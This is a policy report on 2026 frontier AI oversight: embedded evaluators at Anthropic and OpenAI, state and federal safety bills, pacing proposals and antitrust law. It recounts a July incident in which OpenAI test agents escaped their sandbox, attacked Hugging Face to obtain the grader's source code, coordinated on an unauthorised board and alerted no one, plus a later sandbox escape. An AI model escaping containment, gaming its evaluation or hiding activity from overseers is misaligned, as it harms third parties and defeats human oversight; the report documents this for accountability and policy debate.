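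Tests before release can't prevent harm that a model does while its developer is still training it or using it internally. METR argued in January 2025 that such tests were an inadequate basis for managing risk. The attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test, was an example of such harm. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigate the attack. The two nonprofits planned to spend two days at the company but made three visits totalling six days, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

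In September Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement in which developers would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, so they could monitor safety practices. Anthropic committed to this regardless of what its rivals did. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

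METR and Redwood had already tried a version of this at OpenAI. Each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. But OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

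Negotiations over the new promise focused on the publication of evaluators' findings. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 September that OpenAI's principles for assessors also gave companies time to fix problems before publication. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October.

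Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not asking to approve whole reports. Both companies worried that evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. Proposed precautions included having company staff observe evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

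### What Anthropic opened up

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and about the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The six can't access customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

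NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access for Anthropic's outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The top tier adds employee-like access, which only METR has.

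Anthropic argues that it can't make everything public because some details would help malicious actors, while others, such as how it trains its models, are commercially sensitive. Deep access for a few trusted evaluators is meant to give the public well-supported conclusions without revealing those details. This is a reasonable compromise, but excluding architecture from that access could matter. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, the model would be harder to monitor, and evaluators would have good reason to ask how the design worked.

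The company compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for an authority with legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

### What OpenAI opened up

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four assessors, and the table shows their tasks and main limits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can receive unreleased checkpoints, source code and training data where their work requires it.

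| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Four months; OpenAI selects which staff it can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success | One training run; narrower than METR had proposed |
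| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms let assessors see and do much less than an employee can. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so the employee can't raise a concern confidentially.

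Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property and often approves the members of an assessor's team. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the terms on withholding information also appear in Apollo's announcement.

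The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but concludes they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. None of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's main job. They are also short pilots, while Amodei had called for continuing access. In a later post, he thinks Anthropic hasn't delivered the whole promise either. The gap is much smaller there, where METR's staff can talk to employees freely and have access close to that of an internal risk team.

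OpenAI replies that nobody has yet agreed on standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". No law required this access, although OpenAI presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House accord. Transluce is due to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access.

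The limits on conversation have looked more serious since October, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputes his account. Staff who believe him will be more cautious with the new assessors, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

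### How independent evaluators can be

An evaluator is hard to trust if it needs the company's money. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, though it accepts free use of companies' models. It raised commitments of about 71 million dollars in six months of 2026, so it can afford to refuse payment. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and it will pay Accenture directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. An unfavourable report could damage a relationship worth far more to Accenture than the evaluation.

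More than 200 researchers, including Hinton, have signed an open letter from evaluators that proposes, as a remedy, that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. This rule would make Accenture a poor choice. It would be harder to apply to Goodfire, which a developer might want to buy. OpenAI reportedly considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could help when people move between an evaluator and a developer.

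Confidentiality terms can also limit what the public learns. One contract that Reuters saw barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer decides what counts as confidential, it can remove the evidence for an embarrassing conclusion. METR's October 2026 proposals would let evaluators interview staff in private, publish promptly and disclose both redactions and limits on their access. Anthropic accepted much of this for METR. Disclosing redactions lets readers see that evidence is missing and ask why, though it doesn't restore the evidence.

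Evaluators that take no money from a company still depend on it to invite them back. OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack, and the two organisations edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's feedback. They said the report had lost nothing else important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings, according to Reuters. But they acknowledged that their drafting and editing decisions were influenced by a worry about deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents. This admission is stronger evidence of pressure than a critic's suspicion because it comes from an evaluator with independent funding and a reputation to protect.

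The prospect of repeat business puts further pressure on paid evaluators. If an evaluator earns 2 million dollars a year from a developer and expects five more years of work, a harsh report that ends the relationship costs it 10 million dollars, even if no payment depended on its findings. The open letter calls for protection from retaliation, but a company can decline to renew a contract without giving a reason. Long fixed terms would help, as would having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. A legal duty to admit auditors would stop the developer from refusing access, but much of this pressure would remain if the developer could still pick the auditor.

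Some measures to protect trade secrets could make evaluators more dependent on developers. If an evaluator's staff can work at only one developer at a time, a small organisation may have to rely on a single company for access, and would find it harder to compare companies' safety practices. A waiting period for individual staff who move between developers would protect secrets while leaving the organisation free to work with several companies.

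## State laws in the United States and the federal bills of 2026

No American law required Anthropic or OpenAI to give METR access. But state legislatures have made some of the developers' other promises legally binding, especially the promise to publish a safety framework. In 2026, members of Congress proposed bills that would have gone further and overridden some of the state laws.

### California's two attempts

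In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have made developers of the most expensive models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener dropped a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it singled out expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

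Newsom turned to a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their June 2025 report focused mainly on information. It recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report incidents, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders assess risks. It also warned against using training compute alone to decide whom to regulate.

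Wiener's second bill, SB 53, began in January 2025 as a short measure on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. After the experts reported, he added a requirement that large developers publish and follow a safety framework. OpenAI asked the state to treat companies as already compliant if they had signed the EU's code or had a testing agreement with the federal government. Trade associations opposed the bill, while Anthropic endorsed it in September. By then Wiener had cut a requirement for annual outside audits from 2030 and limited the heaviest duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto.

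Developers gained a good deal from the second round. The final law contains no duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement or audit requirement. It stops California's cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk and lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting scheme in place of its own, so OpenAI got part of what it had asked for.

Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework. Before 2026, the company risked only embarrassment. But the law leaves the framework's content largely to the company, which can weaken it as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore legally withdraw a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

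### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a tougher law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to 10 million dollars for a first violation and 30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after the sponsors agreed to replace much of the text with language modelled on SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to 1 million and 3 million dollars. The sponsors kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53's and won a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and called for a federal law.

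| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and 100 million dollars to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with over 500 million dollars in annual revenue | As in SB 53 |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
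| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute; 30% for repeat violations | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars; 3 million for repeat violations |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
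| In force from | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. Two California bills of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with those who check AI systems. As their sponsors first wrote them in 2025, SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct by them.

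### What a fine amounts to

For a company with 30 billion dollars in annual revenue, California's maximum fine of 1 million dollars is 0.003 percent of that revenue, or about 18 minutes' worth. New York's maximum for a repeat violation is 0.01 percent. A company that just reaches the 500-million-dollar threshold would pay at most 0.2 percent in California and 0.6 percent in New York for one violation. The EU can fine the larger company up to 900 million dollars.

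California would have to prove 2,000 separate violations for its fines to cancel the 2-billion-dollar gain from racing in the two-company game. SB 1047 would have come closer, since a developer whose model used 1 billion dollars of training compute could have been fined 100 million for a violation that caused harm. The state laws do more to raise the chance of detection, which is the other half of the compliance condition. They protect employees who report dangers, require companies to report incidents, and forbid false statements about catastrophic risk. A lawsuit for breaking a published promise could also hurt a company more through lost customers and a damaged reputation than through the fine.

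### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a 269-page draft they had released in June. The draft covered subjects from teacher training to cybersecurity, and as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules in a separate one.

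The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in a higher tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Those with over 50 million dollars in revenue and at least 1 billion in spending on AI development over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
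| Very large | Those with over 5 billion dollars in revenue and at least 10 billion in such spending over the same period | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The auditor checks whether a company did what it promised in its framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The verifier instead judges whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate, and can demand unredacted records at any time.

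The bill defines "adequate" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. For example, a model that would bring 200 billion dollars in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing 10 trillion dollars of damage would pass, because the expected damage is 100 billion. The definition sets no upper limit on the risk a model may carry if its benefits are large enough. ARI, an advocacy group for AI safety rules, objects that developers would do this analysis themselves before release, although they have a strong incentive to reach a favourable answer.

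The bill partly deals with evaluators' dependence on the companies they judge. A very large developer would still choose its own verifier and so could drop a strict one. But the Commerce Department would license verifiers, and it would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The exception is when the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. A verifier that was lenient to keep one client could therefore lose its whole business. The rule for auditors is simpler. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, though the developer pays for the audit. This might exclude Accenture if its joint business with Anthropic counts as such an interest.

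According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require new findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could also go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, which would protect developers from ad hoc orders.

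This power covers models that a company is still training or uses only internally, which the EU's power may not. The penalties are also much heavier than those in state law. Breaking the ordinary rules could cost up to 1 million dollars per violation per day. For a company with 30 billion dollars in revenue, one violation that lasted a year could cost 365 million dollars, or 1.2 percent of revenue. Defying an emergency order could cost 10 million dollars a day, or 900 million over the 90 days of a final order, which equals the EU's maximum for a company of this size. Wilful defiance would also be a crime.

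### Whether the rules favour the largest developers

Critics suspect that large developers ask for regulation because their smaller rivals can't afford to comply. The newsletter AI Central calls the large developers' safety campaign regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. It argues that the leading companies already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight, while mid-sized competitors and developers of open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) would have to add these safeguards. It also reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has described the campaign as an attempt to lock out competitors through compliance costs.

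Supporters reply that the rules are aimed at a handful of companies. Representative Scott Peters, quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, called the FRONTIER Act "a targeted bill". The thresholds mostly support this claim. A start-up with 100 million dollars in revenue has only light duties under SB 53, even if it trains a model above 10²⁶ operations. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same start-up would need no auditor until it had spent 1 billion dollars on AI development in three years. The Commerce Department may raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so regulators could not gradually extend the rules to smaller firms.

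The charge has more force for companies just above a threshold. Suppose that a framework, an audit and the staff to manage them cost 10 million dollars a year. That would be 3 percent of the annual development budget of a company that spends 1 billion dollars on AI development over three years, but only 0.05 percent for one that spends 20 billion a year. Even the 3 percent would be a nuisance that rarely decided whether a company could compete.

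The revenue tests also create a gap by exempting some laboratories that could afford to comply. A laboratory that had raised and spent 3 billion dollars but had no product would stay out of the large tier, because that tier requires passing both the revenue and the spending test. It would not have to publish a framework or have an auditor, even though it might have a very capable model. The June draft had an even wider gap. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives that draft's threshold as 500 million dollars in annual revenue.

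The developers' record also fits the accusation poorly. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, which would have burdened newcomers more than SB 53 does. Large developers have tended to accept laws that require roughly what they already do. This suits them without necessarily hurting smaller companies, and it may explain why the accepted laws require so little. AI Central raises the same concern about a line in the White House accord that anticipates turning its measures into law. The industry would benefit more from a federal law that stopped the states from requiring more.

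### The Senate's duty of care

Senate majority leader John Thune, his fellow Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated a separate bill. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reports the terms that Senate aides and others described to Reuters in September. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

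The duty of care resembles the reasonable-care standard that Newsom vetoed two years earlier. The senators considered enforcing it by letting the secretary of commerce demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The power to block a release also goes beyond the FRONTIER Act, which lets the government intervene only after finding that a catastrophe is imminent.

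The senators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. This matters because officials who relied on a company's own results would have little basis for blocking its product. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that on 10 September the bill was as little as a week from introduction. By 29 September the talks had stopped. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that the parties had no agreement and that no committee could take up the bill before the election.

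### Whether Congress should override the states

A federal law can "preempt", or displace, state laws. The technology industry has sought preemption for AI since at least 2025, with little success in Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and cut some broadband funding to states whose laws the administration considered onerous.

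The administration has also successfully pressured individual states without a federal statute. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican's bill with the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. The state acted before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

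The House bill's approach to state law changed twice in six months. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have suspended state laws on how companies build AI for three years. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the duties that accompanied this freeze, including incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification. The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare laws already in force. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and enforce the federal rules instead.

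On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a third version, in which the federal rules would be a minimum that states could exceed. Illinois could then keep an audit stricter than the federal one, which the July bill would have displaced.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an exchange at a conference in December. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, argued that conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small firms, and that companies need one standard for all 50 states. Doug Fiefia, who wrote Utah's bill, replied that states had acted because Congress hadn't, and that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Fiefia accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This is a significant concession, since these are the risks that SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act address. Schruers's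 point about small firms applies better to consumer rules than to these laws, which hardly affect small firms.

A federal minimum would be hard to apply when a state law is stronger in one respect and weaker in another. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours but fines a company at most $3 million. If a federal law allowed more time to report but fined companies $1 million a day, a court that compared the laws duty by duty would keep New York's deadline, but a court that compared them as a whole might not. A minimum also gives developers less reason to support the bill, because they would accept federal audits and still face different state laws.

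### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with majorities of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Obernolte had hoped for a floor vote in December. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January has to be reintroduced.

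Trahan may start again without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that he had not accepted her changes, which also include wider incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Losing him would matter because a Democratic majority can pass a bill in the House but can't make it law alone. A bill normally needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so the 56 Democrats there would need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

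Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no consensus on what a final law should contain. Lawmakers had not decided whether to preempt state laws or whether to create a Senate committee for AI. Cruz still hoped for an agreement on catastrophic risk in the new Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, but he will no longer chair the committee that would write it.

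Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks some measures could win enough Republican votes to override a veto, including whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports and a requirement that companies be able to shut their systems down. Congress could also attach provisions to bills a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill, and he suggests starting with money for CAISI. He doubts that rules to slow development have a large enough majority yet. The measures he considers most likely to pass would mainly help the government find out what developers are doing, as SB 53 does in California.

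## The attempt to slow down together, and antitrust law

While Congress argued over what to require of them, the leading American developers began to talk about slowing down together. Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused or delayed some of their training. The heads of four rival companies also endorsed "pacing", or deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI advances without necessarily stopping it. The companies have not announced a joint limit, and American antitrust law may forbid them to agree on one.

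### From the Hugging Face attack to a call for pacing

In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped the isolated environment in which OpenAI was testing them. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that most of the attacking agents were seeking the source code of the software that would grade their test, and that no agent alerted a person. Researchers later found that a group of agents, probably a different one, had been on the open internet since May. They wrote that OpenAI appeared to have known about this group and never disclosed it.

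OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its latest models, for two weeks by its own account, and delayed work on its next model, Astra. In late September, after agents escaped from a sandbox again, OpenAI said it was pausing training for a second time. It made both decisions alone, in response to its own incidents.

Employees across the industry had meanwhile made a broader request in a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The statement did not commit any employer to slowing down. A copy of the signatory list posted online, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), shows 1,134 signatures on 28 July, including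 533 from Anthropic's staff, 330 from OpenAI's, 191 from Google's and 62 from Meta's. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, but almost a quarter of the signatures were anonymous.

On 8 September one of the signatories, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Members of Congress from both parties responded to his resignation. Coxon also argued that the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American developers easier to reach.

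Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. Developers were using AI to build better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and safety research could not keep up with the results. The Hugging Face attack had also shown that existing safeguards were inadequate. He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer lets independent evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic committed to this alone, and OpenAI followed, with narrower access than Amodei had described.
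2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Governments, including authoritarian ones, reach agreements with one another.

In the second step, as Holland & Knight describe it, companies could agree on checkpoints. For example, a model able to break into software on its own at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety checks before its developer continued developing it. The companies could also agree to limit training compute, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

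### The replies, and talks among three companies

Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, expressed support on the day the essay appeared. Altman wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs. The slowdown Altman describes, then, results from safety work that each company can do by itself. Amodei's second step also includes direct limits on speed, which only make sense if rivals accept them too.

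President Trump rejected the idea. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that he called the prospect of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His opposition mattered because Amodei wanted the government's help with the second step. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told AP that a slowdown was possible in theory, but that the necessary coordination between companies and countries was "highly unrealistic".

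Three of the companies had begun cooperating on safety before Amodei's essay. In mid-September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, disclosed that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been working together for several weeks, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*. Lehane compared the work to the way airlines and aircraft makers have long cooperated on safety while competing for customers. He did not announce any limit on the pace of AI development.

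### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No particular incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

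Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a qualified agency could extend. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

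The comparison is apt because a fixed wait has more effect as development speeds up. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 90 days. With a 14-day wait, it can use its newest model for capabilities research for 76 days before the next one arrives. With a 60-day wait it has 30 days, and with a 90-day wait it has none. It can still use older models, so the 90-day wait keeps its research one generation behind but does not stop it. If AI cut the time between models to 30 days, even a 60-day wait would keep the research two generations behind.

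Six weeks is a modest delay by some measures. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that lost six weeks a year would still advance almost 1.8 times as fast as before. Amodei calls the delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind it. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9 percent that day, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that some funds had to buy because an important stock index was adding the company at the close.

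Tech Trenches objects mainly that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The author also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October, where it listed safety measures among the risks to its business. The prospectus makes the delay more likely to be real, since a company can be sued for false statements to investors. METR's staff inside Anthropic may also be able to check the dates. But OpenAI and Google have no such access, so neither could safely make its own restraint depend on Anthropic's.

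The waiting period is harder to check than the delay because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. A researcher who used the newest model on day three to make it follow instructions more reliably could describe the project as either safety work or other research.

In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but in November it unilaterally delayed training. It controls how long the delay lasts, and Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The blogger thezvi asks him to say whether he would want or oppose a pause that included every relevant party. His answer matters to rivals because it would show whether Anthropic only wants to slow down or would accept a halt if others did.

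### What the companies agreed, and what each did alone

| Measure | Who acted | Joint commitment? | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses in training | OpenAI | No | OpenAI |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | No, though OpenAI copied Anthropic | Each company, under its own contracts |
| Safety cooperation | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | Yes, but with no announced limit on pace | The three companies |
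| Six-week delay in pre-training | Anthropic | No | Anthropic |
| Hold on general releases | Anthropic | No | Anthropic |
| 14-day wait before capabilities research | Anthropic | No | Anthropic |

Almost all the measures that slowed anything were unilateral. The joint work may make models safer, and the White House accord of late September adds a promise of regular meetings, but neither requires a company to slow down. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count, which suggests that its chief's endorsement had little effect on its schedule.

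### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Its best-known targets are cartels, in which rivals fix prices or produce less so that prices rise. A court could see an agreement to slow AI development as similar, because customers would wait longer for better models. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that slows down by itself does not break it.

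Courts judge agreements between companies in two main ways. They treat some kinds, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal "per se", so the companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", usually in three stages. The plaintiff first shows that the agreement harms competition. The companies then show that it also benefits competition, for example through a better product. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved those benefits in a less restrictive way.

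Holland & Knight thinks the choice between the two tests would probably decide a case about pacing. If a court classed the agreement as a "naked" limit on output, meaning its only purpose was to restrict output, safety arguments would be unlikely to save it. According to the firm, a joint promise to slow capabilities looks far worse to a court than a joint investment in safety research that leaves each company to set its own timetable, even if both have the same motive.

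In two cases, the Supreme Court rejected arguments that an agreement to restrict competition served the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them. They argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington refused new cases until the city paid them more. They said better pay would give their clients a better defence, but the court found the boycott illegal per se.

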